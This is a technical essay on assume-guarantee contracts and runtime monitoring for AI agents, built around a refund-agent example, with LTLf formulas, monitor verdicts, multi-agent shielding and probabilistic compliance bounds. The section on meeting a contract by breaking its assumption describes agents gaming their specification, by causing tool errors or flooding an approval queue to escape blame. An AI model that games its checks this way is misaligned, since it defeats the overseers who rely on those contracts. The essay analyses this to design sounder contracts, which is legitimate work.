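An author who wants the distinction in an assume-guarantee contract has to write it into the formulas that define A and G. In *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026) do this for systems that run forever, building both A and G from initial conditions, invariants, and conditions that must hold infinitely often. In their example, the supervisor of an automatic emergency brake starts in the mode "moving", is always in exactly one of the modes moving, decelerating and stopped, and returns to moving infinitely often. These infinite runs have no last position where a final guarantee could apply. A refund case does end, so its contract needs a logic for finite runs.

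### Writing the line in LTLf

LTLf, on which De Giacomo and Vardi published in 2013, restricts Pnueli's temporal logic to finite runs. Its formulas combine predicates with "and", "or", "not" and a few operators that refer to other positions in the run. In a run with positions 1 to n:

- *next* φ holds if there is a next position and φ holds there.
- *eventually* φ holds if φ holds now or at some later position.
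- *always* φ holds if φ holds now and at every later position.
- φ *until* ψ holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position from now until just before it.

A run satisfies a formula if the formula holds at position 1.

The end of the run needs no new operator. At position n there is no next position, so even "next true" is false there. The formula ¬next true, usually abbreviated as *last*, therefore holds only at the last position. With it, the typical conditions of an agent's contract take these forms:

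| Condition | Formula |
|---|---|
| Invariant: φ holds throughout | always φ |
| Final goal: φ holds at the end | eventually (last ∧ φ) |
| Order: no b before the first a | (¬b until a) ∨ always ¬b |
| Response obligation: b follows every a | always (a → eventually b) |

Xiao and colleagues use the order formula for a refund that must follow a policy check. The part after ∨ covers runs without any refund. Without it, ¬refund until approve also requires an approval to occur. Another of their examples has this stronger form. If a supervisor rejects a claim and the agent correctly pays nothing, the run satisfies the weaker formula but breaks the stronger one.

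The response formula `always (refund → eventually confirm)` does not require a separate confirmation for each refund. The run (approve, refund 20, refund 20, confirm) satisfies it because the single confirmation comes after both refunds. A shop that wants a confirmation after each refund and before the next can write `always (refund → next (¬refund until confirm))`.

The meaning of *next* depends on what counts as a position. In the refund example every event is a position, but in ContrAgent only the agent's actions are, and a tool's reply is recorded as part of the call. The supervisor's approval would therefore be recorded in ContrAgent as the reply to a call requesting it, and *next* would mean the agent's next action.

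### The refund contract in both forms

Let *start* be the amount in the case record when the case opens and *paid* the current amount. The refund contract from the previous section then becomes:

| Rule | Reactive triple | Assume-guarantee contract in LTLf |
|---|---|---|
| The record starts at zero | Precondition: paid = 0 | Assumption: start = 0 |
| No refund before approval | Pericondition and postcondition: Ordered(tt) | (¬refund until approve) ∨ always ¬refund |
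| At most 50 dollars | Pericondition and postcondition: Total(tt) ≤ 50 | always (total ≤ 50) |
| Ready to confirm while a confirmation is outstanding | Pericondition: Owed(tt) ⇒ confirm ∉ ref′ | None |
| A confirmation follows every refund | Postcondition: ¬Owed(tt) | always (refund → eventually confirm) |
| The record is correct at the end | Postcondition: paid′ = Total(tt) | eventually (last ∧ paid = total) |

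The guarantee G is the conjunction of the formulas in the right-hand column below the assumption. The order rule and the limit each appear once instead of twice because *always* and *until* cover the final position as well as the earlier ones. The last formula applies only at the end because the agent updates its record after the money has left, and a formula required to hold at every position could be false between those two steps.

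The readiness rule has no counterpart because a run contains only what happened. If a confirmation is missing, the run does not show whether the agent did not try to send it or the mail system rejected it. Recording attempts too, with a predicate that is true whenever the agent calls the confirmation tool, partly fixes this. The contract can then assume that the mail system accepts every attempt and require the agent to make one.

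The general theory of assume-guarantee contracts can represent the agent that exchanges messages forever, but LTLf cannot, because it covers only finite runs. In practice, the session eventually ends, and the resulting finite run violates the formula if no confirmation has come.

The contract writer must also decide whether a condition belongs in the assumption or in a trigger within the guarantee. Suppose the writer makes "eventually approve" the assumption, reasoning that the refund rules matter only if the supervisor approves. If the agent then refunds without approval and the supervisor never approves, the assumption is false and the agent has not violated the contract. The contract therefore requires nothing of the agent in exactly the runs for which the shop wrote the order rule. A condition used as a trigger activates a single duty and leaves the rest of the guarantee in force. ContrAgent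 allows assumptions to use only predicates that the environment decides, such as what a tool returns, and not those that the agent decides, such as which tool it calls. This restriction would not prevent the mistake, since the supervisor's approval is decided by the environment.

### Four verdicts on a prefix

A formula is true or false of a complete run, but a monitor has to report on a run that is still growing. ContrAgent uses four verdicts from research on runtime verification, the checking of programs while they run:

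- *Permanently true*: the formula holds however the run continues.
- *Permanently false*: the formula fails however the run continues.
- *Currently true*: the formula would hold if the run ended now, but some continuation breaks it.
- *Currently false*: the formula would fail if the run ended now, but some continuation satisfies it.

An invariant such as the refund limit starts out currently true and becomes permanently false at the first violation. The order rule also starts out currently true, but an approval makes it permanently true and a refund without one makes it permanently false. In the refund-first run, the verdict is therefore final after one event. A response obligation becomes currently false at each refund and currently true again at the next confirmation. When the session ends, a currently true formula counts as satisfied and a currently false one counts as broken.

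Each LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states that changes state as it reads the run. Its current state determines the verdict, and it accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. The automaton for the duty to confirm needs only two states. It accepts in "nothing outstanding" and rejects in "confirmation outstanding". Each state can be reached from the other, so neither verdict is permanent. The automaton for the order rule enters a third kind of state after a premature refund, from which it can never reach an accepting state.

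How an author writes a rule can affect the verdict even when the set of runs stays the same. ContrAgent keeps the refund total in a counter outside the automaton, and the automaton receives only whether total ≤ 50 is true at each position. Because the total never falls, always (total ≤ 50) and eventually (last ∧ total ≤ 50) describe the same possible runs, but the automaton does not encode that fact. After a 500-dollar refund, the first formula is therefore permanently false, while the second is only currently false. The first triggers an alarm at the refund, and the second only when the session ends.

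### IDLE, ACTIVE and FAIL

ContrAgent evaluates the assumption and the guarantee separately and reduces the result to one of three values:

| Value | While the session is open | When it has ended |
|---|---|---|
| IDLE | The assumption is permanently false | The run breaks the assumption |
| FAIL | The guarantee is permanently false and the assumption is not | The run satisfies the assumption but breaks the guarantee |
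| ACTIVE | Every other case | The run satisfies both |

FAIL is 0, IDLE is 1, and ACTIVE lies between them. This order makes many contracts easy to summarise, because a lowest value of 0 means the agent has broken at least one guarantee, and a highest value of 1 means the environment has broken at least one assumption.

The reduction loses information that matters during a task. Four verdicts on the assumption and four on the guarantee make sixteen combinations, and ACTIVE covers nine of them. A case can be ACTIVE when the agent has done everything required, but also when the customer is still waiting for a confirmation, so Xiao and colleagues warn that ACTIVE does not mean that every required action has occurred. Someone deciding whether to close a case needs the verdict on the guarantee itself, which is currently true in the first situation and currently false in the second.

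### A confirmation that never comes

Suppose the case record starts at zero, the supervisor approves, and the agent refunds 40 dollars and records the payment correctly. The customer then asks how long the transfer will take. The agent answers this question and a later one about another product, but neither message is the required confirmation. The customer leaves and the session ends.

| Event | Order rule | Limit | Duty to confirm | ContrAgent's value |
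|---|---|---|---|---|
| approve | Permanently true | Currently true | Currently true | ACTIVE |
| refund 40 | Permanently true | Currently true | Currently false | ACTIVE |
| first message | Permanently true | Currently true | Currently false | ACTIVE |
| second message | Permanently true | Currently true | Currently false | ACTIVE |
| Session ends | True | True | False | FAIL |

The refund moves the automaton that tracks the duty to confirm into the state "confirmation outstanding", and the messages do not change that state. When the session ends, the run is complete, so the value changes from ACTIVE to FAIL even though the agent does nothing at that moment.

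This cannot happen when the guarantee is a safety property. Xiao and colleagues prove that if the assumption holds over the complete run, such a guarantee ends in FAIL exactly when some prefix was already at FAIL. An open-ended duty to respond therefore needs a separate check at the end. Before giving the final value, ContrAgent reminds the agent of every outstanding duty, so the agent in this example would get one more chance to confirm.

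A deadline moves the failure into the task. With always (refund → next confirm), the first message would already make the guarantee permanently false. If the shop allows one other event in between, the formula is

always (refund → (next confirm ∨ next next confirm))

It would become permanently false at the second message. Both versions would penalise an agent that answers a few urgent questions and then confirms.

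Without a deadline, the result depends on when the session ends. If the customer's chat window stays open for a month, the contract stays ACTIVE for a month. A shop that wants an answer sooner has to limit the session length or the time allowed for confirming.

### Where recent contract formats put the conditions

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes a contract format in which time limits are central. It cites an incident from late 2025 in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a $47,000 bill. The contract has seven parts: inputs, outputs, permitted skills, resource budgets, a duration, success criteria and termination conditions. The skills, budgets and duration apply throughout the task. Each success criterion has a weight, and the contract is fulfilled once the total weight of the satisfied criteria reaches a threshold.

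One could treat refunds as a resource with a budget of 50 dollars. The format's definitions are inconsistent for a refund of exactly 50, since the budget allows consumption up to and including the limit, but a contract becomes "violated" as soon as consumption reaches it. The order rule is harder to express, because a skill is either permitted for the whole contract or not at all. Suppose the criteria are a refund paid (weight 0.4), an approval on file (0.4) and a confirmation sent (0.2), with a threshold of 0.8. The contract is then fulfilled after the first two events in both the approve-first and the refund-first run, before any confirmation.

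In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) writes contracts mostly in plain language so that business owners can review them. A contract has five parts: context and preconditions (C), the input (I), acceptable outcomes (A), a verdict procedure (V) and an operating envelope (G). A and G do not stand for assumption and guarantee here. The operating envelope limits time, cost and tool calls and sets security prohibitions. The verdict procedure grades the whole run using both coded checks and a language model's judgements.

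A coded check could test the order of events, but the format does not require writers to state when a rule applies. In one of Song's test scenarios, a customer submits a product review while the service that holds the moderation policy is down. The expected outcome is that the agent keeps the review unpublished, tells the customer that it cannot retrieve the policy, and passes the case to a human. The agent must keep the review unpublished at every step but only has to pass the case on by the end, yet both requirements are written in the same field. Song offers no proofs and names Bhardwaj's *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, which defines satisfaction in terms of probability, as the more formal approach.

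| Format | Mid-task conditions | Final conditions | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Contracts (Ye and Tan) | Permitted skills, resource budgets, duration | Output requirements and weighted success criteria | Runs that use the same skills and resources in a different order |
| Behaviour contract (Song) | Operating envelope and rules on what the agent must or must not do | Acceptable outcomes | Rules for every step and rules for the end, unless the verdict procedure encodes the difference |
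| ContrAgent (Xiao and colleagues) | Formulas with *always* and *until* in the guarantee | Formulas about the last position, and response obligations still open when the session ends | In its value ACTIVE, a case with nothing outstanding and one with a duty outstanding |
| Reactive triple | Pericondition | Postcondition | Without a deadline, an agent that will eventually confirm and one that postpones it forever |

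## When the assumption fails part-way through a task

So far, the refund contract has assumed only that the case record starts at zero, which is true or false before the agent acts. Other assumptions can fail in the middle of a case. Suppose the shop also assumes that the payment system never returns an error, because an agent that cannot read payment data may make mistakes through no fault of its own. The assumption A is now "always no error". To keep the example small, let the guarantee G be only the order rule, which forbids a refund before approval.

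One case runs for ten steps:

- Steps 1 and 2: the agent greets the customer and looks up the order.
- Step 3: the agent refunds 40 dollars without approval.
- Steps 4 to 9: the agent answers the customer's questions.
- Step 10: the agent asks the payment system for the status of the refund, and the system returns an error. The case closes.

The agent broke the order rule at step 3, while the assumption still held. Whether it also broke the contract depends on the theory.

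### Three verdicts on one run

An assume-guarantee contract permits every run in G ∪ ¬A. The error at step 10 puts this run in ¬A, so the contract permits it, even though the error had nothing to do with the refund and came seven steps after it. "A implies G" is evaluated only over the complete run, so it doesn't matter whether A or G failed first.

Although this single run does not violate the contract, the agent as a whole usually does. Its action at step 3 could not depend on what the payment system would do at step 10. If the system can also answer without an error, there is another run with the same first nine steps that satisfies A and breaks G, so the agent does not implement the contract. This is hard to show from a log, because a session exposes only one of a component's behaviours, as Xiao and colleagues point out. An auditor who has only the log with the error would have to argue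 from a run that never took place.

Reactive contracts lead to the opposite verdict on the same run. Foster and colleagues require every precondition to be *prefix-closed*, meaning that if a trace satisfies it, so does every prefix of that trace. They prove that this is equivalent to their rule that no extension of a trace can repair a broken precondition. "No error in tt" is prefix-closed, but "the supervisor eventually answers" is not, because a trace that contains the answer satisfies it while the part before the answer does not. The precondition of a reactive contract therefore cannot depend on later events.

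The contract's formula applies to each observation of the agent separately. Two of them matter here:

- After step 3, the agent is waiting for the customer's next question. The trace contains no error, so the precondition holds and the pericondition must hold too. But the trace contains a refund and no approval, so Ordered(tt) is false and this observation breaks the contract.
- After step 10, the trace contains an error. The precondition is false, and the contract allows any behaviour.

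An agent meets the contract only if all its observations satisfy the formula, so the agent still breaks the contract if an earlier observation violates the formula and a later one satisfies it. If the error had come at step 3 and the refund at step 10, the precondition would have been false in every observation containing the refund, and the agent would not have broken the contract.

ContrAgent gives both answers, depending on when one asks:

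| Point in the run | Assumption | Guarantee | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 1–2 | Currently true | Currently true | ACTIVE |
| Steps 3–9 | Currently true | Permanently false | FAIL |
| Step 10 | Permanently false | Permanently false | IDLE |
| Session ends | False | False | IDLE |

The value changes at step 10 because FAIL requires an assumption that is not yet permanently false. In live use, ContrAgent checks each tool call before it runs, so it would block the refund at step 3. When it evaluates a recorded run, it reports only the final value, which here does not indicate a failure by the agent.

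This is why the proposition that live and final verdicts agree for safety guarantees requires the complete run to satisfy A. Even without this condition, a final FAIL implies that some prefix was already at FAIL, because the run must have satisfied A and broken G. The converse does need the condition. When a prefix is at FAIL, the guarantee is lost for good, but the final verdict is FAIL only if the assumption holds to the end. When an assumption depends on future observations, Xiao and colleagues therefore treat blame as conditional until the session ends.

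Someone evaluating logs could avoid the problem by recording and comparing the steps at which the two formulas became permanently false. Here the guarantee failed at step 3 and the assumption at step 10. This comparison doesn't resolve ties, which can occur if the payment system pays out the unapproved refund and then answers that same call with an error. ContrAgent stores the call and the reply in one record, so both formulas fail at the same position and the value is IDLE.

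### Guarantees that last one step longer

Researchers working on concurrent programs faced this problem in the early 1980s. They solved it by making the guarantee depend on how long the assumption has held.

Misra and Chandy (1981) did this for processes that exchange messages, in a style later called *assumption-commitment*. The guarantee must hold at the start, and if the assumption holds up to and including point k of a trace, the guarantee must hold up to and including point k + 1. In the refund case, no error occurs through step 2, so the order rule must hold through step 3.

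Jones's rely-guarantee method does the same for shared variables. Foster and colleagues summarise it as a quintuple {p, r} c {g, q}. If the initial state satisfies p and every step of the environment satisfies r, then program c satisfies g at each of its own steps and terminates in a state satisfying q. Suppose the agent and the supervisor both write to the shop's database:

| | Relies on (r) | Guarantees at each step (g) |
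|---|---|---|
| Agent | Nobody else changes *paid* or withdraws an approval | It leaves *approved* alone, and raises *paid* only if *approved* is true |
| Supervisor | Nobody else changes *approved* | It leaves *paid* alone and never withdraws an approval |

Running the two programs together requires two proofs. The first, which is easy here, shows that each program's guarantee implies what the other relies on. The second shows that their steps together achieve the postcondition. By this method, the agent is at fault in the first three steps of the case, because *paid* rises while *approved* is false and nobody else has broken the agent's rely condition. A reactive precondition covers both p and r.

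Abadi and Lamport turned the idea into a temporal operator in 1995. A run satisfies their combination of A and G if

1. the complete run satisfies "A implies G", and
2. for every n, if A holds for the first n states, then G holds for the first n + 1.

A property "holds for the first n states" if some continuation of those states satisfies it. Counting one state per step, the ten-step run meets condition 1 but fails condition 2 at n = 2. The extra step also means that a run violates the specification if the assumption and the guarantee first fail at the same step. If both first fail at step 3, for example, the assumption held for two steps, so the guarantee should have held for three. Requiring the extra step is reasonable when a component cannot react to what its environment does in the same step.

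| | Refund at step 3, error at step 10 | Error at step 3, refund at step 10 | Both at the same step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain implication | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| Reactive contract | Broken | Kept | Depends on which event comes first in the trace |
| ContrAgent, live | FAIL from step 3, IDLE from step 10 | IDLE from step 3 | IDLE |
| ContrAgent, final | IDLE | IDLE | IDLE |
| Abadi and Lamport | Broken | Kept | Broken |

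### Two agents that rely on each other

The extra step has a second use when several agents have contracts. Suppose a refund agent and a records agent each store a copy of the amount to refund, initially 40 dollars. At every step, each agent replaces its copy with the value the other agent's copy had one step earlier.

Each agent guarantees that its copy never exceeds 50, assuming the other's copy never does. The extra step makes this argument a valid induction, although it looks circular. For n = 0, the assumption covers no states and holds trivially, so each agent must respect the limit in the first state. If both respect it for the first n states, each contract requires its agent to respect it in state n + 1. Both copies therefore stay within the limit forever.

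If the two agents are replaced with faulty ones that both jump to 500 in the second state, each satisfies the plain implication, because the other's copy also exceeds 50. Each also satisfies the stricter condition of respecting the limit for exactly as long as the other does. Both agents therefore satisfy their contracts while the system breaks the limit. The extra step rules this out because both copies were within the limit in the first state, so each agent had to respect it in the second.

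With a liveness guarantee, the argument fails even for the original agents. Suppose each agent guarantees that its own copy eventually becomes 0, assuming that the other's eventually does. Each keeps this contract, because it would copy the 0 one step after the other agent reached it, but both copies stay at 40 forever. Condition 2 does not rule this out. Any finite sequence of states could still continue to a 0, so "eventually 0" always "holds for the first n states", and the contract requires only the plain implication.

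Adding deadlines shows why the circular reasoning fails. Suppose each agent promises that its copy will be 0 by state n + 1 if the other agent's copy is 0 by state n. Tracing these promises backwards leads to the first state, where one copy would have to be 0 without depending on the other. The usual fix is to break the circle, for example by having the records agent set its copy to 0 unconditionally.

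Foster and colleagues calculate a precondition for the combination of parallel programs instead of assuming that the programs are compatible. Either program can break the other's precondition while waiting or after terminating. The combined precondition excludes all four cases.

### Meeting a contract by breaking its assumption

A policy trained to satisfy "A implies G" can succeed by making G true or by making A false. Suppose the agent in the ten-step case caused the error itself by sending a malformed status request. Sending one such request at the end of every case satisfies the implication, whatever the agent did before, so training that rewards runs for satisfying the implication would reinforce this behavior. The argument from the agent's other runs no longer helps either, because an agent that always sends the bad request has no run in which A holds and therefore formally implements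 the contract.

ContrAgent restricts which predicates an assumption may use, but the restriction does not prevent this because it allows tool results, which often depend on what the agent sent.

The problem is well known for Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), the format that Narter and colleagues use for systems that run forever. A GR(1) specification is a single implication from the assumptions to the guarantees. For a refund desk that never closes, the assumption might be that the supervisor's queue is empty infinitely often, and the guarantee that the desk pays a due refund infinitely often. A policy can keep the queue from ever emptying by constantly sending needless approval requests. The assumption is then false, so the policy satisfies the specification without paying anyone.

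Strengthening an assumption can make it easier to violate. In the emergency-brake example by Narter and colleagues, traffic is "urgent" when an obstacle is within 10 metres and "warning" between 10 and 15 metres. An earlier case study had assumed that "not urgent" and "not warning" each recur infinitely often. But traffic that alternates between the two conditions satisfies both assumptions and still prevents the car from ever moving. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that moments with neither condition recur infinitely often. This makes the guarantee to keep moving achievable, but the assumption also fails in more runs. Their contract treats the distance to the obstacle as an input. On a real road, the car's own speed affects that distance, so a controller that pulls up close to an obstacle could itself create the urgent or warning condition.

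Abadi and Lamport's operator prevents an agent from excusing a violation afterwards, but the agent can still send the malformed request at step 1 and pay the refund at step 2. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck proposed a stronger requirement for GR(1) in 2019: the controller must always leave the environment able to meet its recurring conditions. The policy that floods the queue does not meet this requirement. A contract writer can also choose an assumption that the agent cannot break, such as "the payment system answers every well-formed request without an error".

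During training, a simpler option is to reward only runs in which A and G both hold. The agent then gains nothing by making A false. However, it also loses reward for outages it did not cause, which makes the training signal noisier and may teach it to avoid tools that often fail.

### Contracts between agents that learn together

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several policies learn at once, and each is part of the others' environment. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) uses circular contracts in this setting. Each agent has a shield, a filter that removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses. In the paper's smallest example, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and only the joint choice (1, 1) is unsafe. The team's reward is highest for (1, 0). If each shield allows only actions that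 are safe whatever the other agent does, both agents must choose 0. If the second agent guarantees that it will always choose 0, the first agent's shield can allow 1.

A contract in this system gives every agent one safety obligation in temporal logic, and the obligations together must imply the team's safety rule. Each agent assumes that all the others meet their obligations. To check a contract, the algorithm tracks the obligations with automata and combines these with a finite model of the environment. It starts with all the combined states and repeatedly deletes any state in which

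- an agent has already broken its obligation, or
- no choice of allowed actions, with at least one for each agent, keeps every possible next state among those that remain.

If the initial state survives, the contract is certified. Each agent may then pick any of its allowed actions without consulting the others, provided it can tell from its own observations which actions are allowed.

Adalat and colleagues prove this sound by induction over time steps. The first state survives, and every allowed joint action leads to another surviving state. Like the argument about the 50-dollar limit, the proof covers only safety. The shields enforce all the obligations at once, so there is no opportunity to break an assumption first. But the proof depends on the model including every transition that can happen.

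They tested the method on six small cooperative tasks, with three training runs per setting. In one task, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs to a goal. The safety rule is that the runner must always have a way back until the team reaches the goal. An ordinary shield has to allow for a door-holder walking away, so it keeps the runner out of the doorways. The runner may cross under a contract in which both holders guarantee that they will stay on their plates. For the rules in two other tasks, a warehouse and a routing grid, no set of separate ordinary shields works.

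The search certified only 22 of 12,001 candidate contracts for a line of cars keeping safe distances, and 390 of 4,097 for a food-gathering task. A learning algorithm then chose among the certified contracts by team reward, switching only between episodes. Where ordinary shields were possible, teams using the contracts earned more reward than teams using shields and came close to the performance of a team under central control. The method can preserve the best safe behaviour only if some contract in the library permits it, and the search considered only very short formulas.

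*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) avoids circular assumptions by letting only one subtask run at a time. An automaton describes the order of events that completes the team's task. Each contract covers one or more of these events and sets a time limit and a required probability of success for each. While the assigned agent works on an event, all the others idle, and the theory assumes that idle agents do not interfere. An agent therefore relies on what its teammates have already done and on their staying out of the way, not on what they will do next. An idle agent can still help, for example by standing on a pressure plate to keep a gate open.

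The system also learns which agent suits which contract. In a maze with agents that move like a chess king, knight and rook, the team must press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. After about 940,000 training steps on one route, the king succeeded in only 1% of attempts at the first plate and 55% at the throne. The algorithm switched to another route and later assigned several of that route's plates to the knight and the rook. The resulting team completed the maze in the one demonstration that Klukas and Neary report.

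Klukas and Neary observed success in every final evaluation on three other benchmarks, with five training runs each. The comparison systems took roughly 7 to 11 times as long in a short timing test. That test does not isolate the effect of the contracts, because the comparison systems also used a different learning algorithm. Handling events one at a time made episodes somewhat longer in some environments.

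The contracts require each success probability to hold from the worst state in which a subtask can start. Klukas and Neary instead estimated each probability as the share of successes in 128 test episodes from a range of starting states, and state that these estimates are not certified lower bounds.

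## Guarantees that hold only with some probability

The contracts so far must hold on every run, which testing a trained policy cannot establish. Tests can support the claim that at least a fraction p of runs from a given distribution satisfy the contract. This claim covers only that distribution. A refund agent that followed the order rule in 99% of last month's cases may follow it in far fewer once customers find a wording that gets it to skip the approval.

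Attaching a probability to an assume-guarantee contract requires choosing whether the probability applies to the implication "A implies G" or to G given A, where A is the assumption and G is the guarantee. Suppose the contract assumes a supervisor is on duty, one is on duty in only 10% of cases, and the agent breaks the guarantee in all of those cases. The implication then holds in 90% of runs, but the probability of G given A is zero. The conditional probability is the better measure if A is settled before the agent acts. If the agent can influence A, it can raise the conditional probability by making A false in runs where it breaks G. For example, if A requires that no payment errors occur, an agent that causes one after each unapproved refund removes those runs from the sample.

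### Per step, per run, and how sure

Three numbers that people often quote interchangeably mean different things:

- The per-step probability is the chance that a given step breaks no rule.
- The per-run probability is the chance that a whole run contains no step that breaks a rule.
- The confidence level describes the estimate. A method with 95% confidence produces a lower bound that really is below the true probability at least 95% of the time.

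*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for verifying vehicles and other machines with learned components. Its motivating example is a regulation for automatic emergency braking that requires, with confidence z, that in at least y% of cases a car never comes within x metres of the car ahead. This is a mid-task guarantee because the car must keep its distance throughout the run. The figure y is the minimum probability that a run meets this requirement, and z is the level of confidence in y that the tests support.

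Suppose the refund agent complies in all 100 independent test cases. Then, with 95% confidence, its probability of complying on each run is at least 0.97, because an agent with a probability of 0.97 would pass all 100 cases only about 5% of the time. Supporting a lower bound of 0.99 at the same confidence takes 299 cases without a violation, and 0.999 takes about 3,000. Further testing can raise the lower bound, but it doesn't make the agent more likely to comply.

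### A hundred steps at 99 percent

*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the example of an agent that complies with probability 0.99 at each of 100 independent steps. Its probability of completing the session without a violation is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. To raise that to 0.99, the agent would need to comply with probability of about 0.9999 at each step.

A final guarantee is tested once per run, so if the closing state is correct with probability 0.99, that probability is the same whether the case took ten steps or a hundred. This applies only to conditions on the final state. A postcondition on the trace, such as Ordered(tt) in the refund contract, fails in every completed run in which the mid-task rule failed. For a mid-task rule, the exponent should count only the steps at which the rule could be broken. If only two of the hundred steps offer an opportunity to pay a refund,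 the order rule holds with probability 0.99², or about 0.98.

Independence matters even more. Keep the average per-step compliance at 0.99 over 100 steps, and change only how the violations are spread:

| Spread of violations | Runs with no violation |
|---|---|
| Independent from step to step | 37% |
| All in 1% of runs, where every step is a violation | 99% |
| Exactly one in every run, at a random step | 0% |

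The last two rows are the extremes. However the steps' failures depend on each other, a run cannot be clean more often than its least reliable step. By the *union bound*, the probability that some step fails is at most the sum of the steps' failure probabilities. Here the sum is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the bound doesn't rule out a failure in every run. A per-step rate of 99% is therefore compatible with any per-run rate from 0% to 99%, and someone who wants the per-run rate should measure it by counting clean runs.

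### Hard and soft constraints

Bhardwaj's ABC contract format is designed for agents that make occasional mistakes. A contract contains preconditions on the initial state, invariants on states, and what he calls governance constraints on actions, such as spending limits. Each invariant or governance constraint is either *hard* or *soft*. A single violation of a hard constraint breaches the contract. A soft constraint may be violated temporarily if the agent recovers in time. A recovery mechanism maps the violated constraint and the current state to a short sequence of corrective actions. If no such sequence is defined, the monitor refers the case to a person or a coordinating program.

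An agent (p, δ, k)-satisfies a contract over a session of T steps if two statements are true, both conditional on the preconditions:

1. With probability at least p, every hard constraint holds at every step.
2. With probability at least p, whenever the share of soft constraints that hold falls below 1 − δ, it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps and before the session ends.

So p is a per-run probability in both statements, and the definition is a full mid-task guarantee. But the two statements are separate, so with p = 0.99, the union bound gives a lower bound of only 0.98 on the probability that a session satisfies both.

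For the refund agent, "every refund on record has an approval on record" and "total at most 50" would be hard invariants. "No refund lacks a confirmation" would be soft, since it has to be false for a moment after each refund, and the corrective action would be a prompt to send the confirmation. Because the tolerance δ applies to the share of soft constraints, a contract with ten of them and δ = 0.1 allows the same one to fail at every step. If that is the confirmation constraint, an agent that never confirms still satisfies the contract.

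The notation already has a second meaning. According to *AgentAssay* (2026), which describes a method for regression-testing agents, the same framework defines k as a number of consecutive observations, p as a threshold for the success rate observed in them, and δ as a limit on a "drift" score. An observed rate of 0.95 over 20 observations is weak evidence for a probability of 0.95, so readers need to know which definition "(0.95, 0.1, 20)" uses.

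Bhardwaj's headline figure of "88–100% hard constraint compliance" is the average share of hard constraints that held per turn when seven language models acted as financial advisers in six-turn sessions, so it isn't a value of p either. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.946, with 1.93 hard violations per session, which implies about 36 checks per session. If violations were independent, about 14% of the sessions would have been free of them. Depending on how violations clustered, the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 95%.

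### What recovery buys

Bhardwaj argues that recovery changes the arithmetic of long sessions. Let q be the per-step probability of compliance and r the probability that the mechanism repairs a violation within the window. A step ends in an unrepaired violation with probability (1 − q)(1 − r), so by the union bound

P(every violation is repaired) ≥ 1 − T(1 − q)(1 − r).

With q = 0.99, T = 100 and r = 0.95, the right-hand side is 0.95. Bhardwaj compares this with the earlier 0.37 and concludes that recovery turns exponential decay into linear decay.

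The calculation is right, but the two figures are probabilities of different events. The probability that nothing goes wrong is 0.37, with or without the recovery mechanism, while 0.95 is the probability that whatever goes wrong gets repaired. The linear shape comes from using the union bound for the second figure and an exact formula for the first, not from recovery. Under the lemma's own independence assumption, the exact value of the second probability is (1 − 0.0005)¹⁰⁰, which is also exponential but with a much smaller rate.

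The bound then depends on the recovery rate r. In 12-turn sessions, Bhardwaj measured recovery rates of 100% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, 50% for Llama 3.3 70B and 17% for Mistral Large 3. At 17%, the bound for the example drops to 0.17, which is below the probability of having no violation at all. When he removed the recovery mechanism in another experiment, the number of soft violations per session stayed the same to two decimals for all four models. In describing the software, Bhardwaj says the monitor scores a turn before any repair, in which case these counts cannot show whether repair works. But in describing the experiments, he says it scores the corrected response, in which case repair did not reduce the number of violations.

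### From invariant to final guarantee

How much a mid-task guarantee with recovery constrains the middle of the task depends on the recovery window k. With k = 0, compliance would have to return in the same step in which it fell, which is impossible. It may therefore never fall, and the soft constraints form an ordinary invariant (up to the tolerance δ). With k at least as large as T, every window reaches the end of the session, and the condition reduces to a final guarantee of compliance at the last step. A violation at that step cannot be repaired later, while any earlier violation is allowed if compliance returns by then.

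A soft constraint allows an agent to be out of compliance for at most k steps in a row. Bhardwaj calls this bounded liveness. Like any duty with a deadline, it is a safety property, because once a prefix contains k + 1 consecutive violations, no continuation can satisfy it.

Even a short recovery window can remove the distinction that the contract was written to make. If the approval rule is soft with k = 1, the refund-first run (refund 40, approve, confirm) satisfies the contract. After the first event, a refund is on record without an approval, but the second event supplies the approval, so the constraint recovers within one step.

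Whether that is acceptable depends on what the violation did in the meantime. A late confirmation repairs most of the harm of a missing one, but a late approval only changes the record, because the money left the shop before anyone looked at the case. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026), on the supervision of agents at run time, bases an objection on this difference. Blocking a legitimate action does some harm, but a person can reverse the decision, whereas leaked data and settled fraud can't be reversed. The paper therefore objects to recovery that loosens a threshold after a violation, which an attacker could provoke on purpose. That part of the objection doesn't apply to Bhardwaj's mechanism, which issues corrective actions and doesn't need to loosen anything. The difference still matters when writing a contract, because a constraint can be soft only if some available action really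 undoes the harm.

ABC also bounds an agent's average drift, a score between 0 and 1 that combines violated constraints with changes in the agent's choice of actions. In the model, drift grows at a natural rate α, enforcement pulls it back at a rate γ, and the long-run average is α/γ. The condition γ > α only keeps this average below 1, and the score cannot exceed 1 anyway. A low average also does not show how high drift gets at the worst step of a particular run. In the 12-turn sessions, drift rose in the second half.

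### Agents that fail together

When several agents handle a task in sequence, the first ABC paper multiplies the reliabilities of the agents and of the handoffs between them. Five agents at 0.95 and four handoffs at 0.98 give about 0.71. This assumes that, given a proper handoff, each agent's success is independent of what happened inside the previous agent. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the assumption in the August 2026 sequel, *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, by running 18,000 retail and financial tasks through pairs of agents, in which the first passed its work to the second. Fixed code, rather than a language model, scored each agent against the hard clauses of its contract. The first agent always ran mistral-small-24b. The second ran the same model, a smaller one from the same vendor, or one from a different vendor, on 6,000 tasks each.

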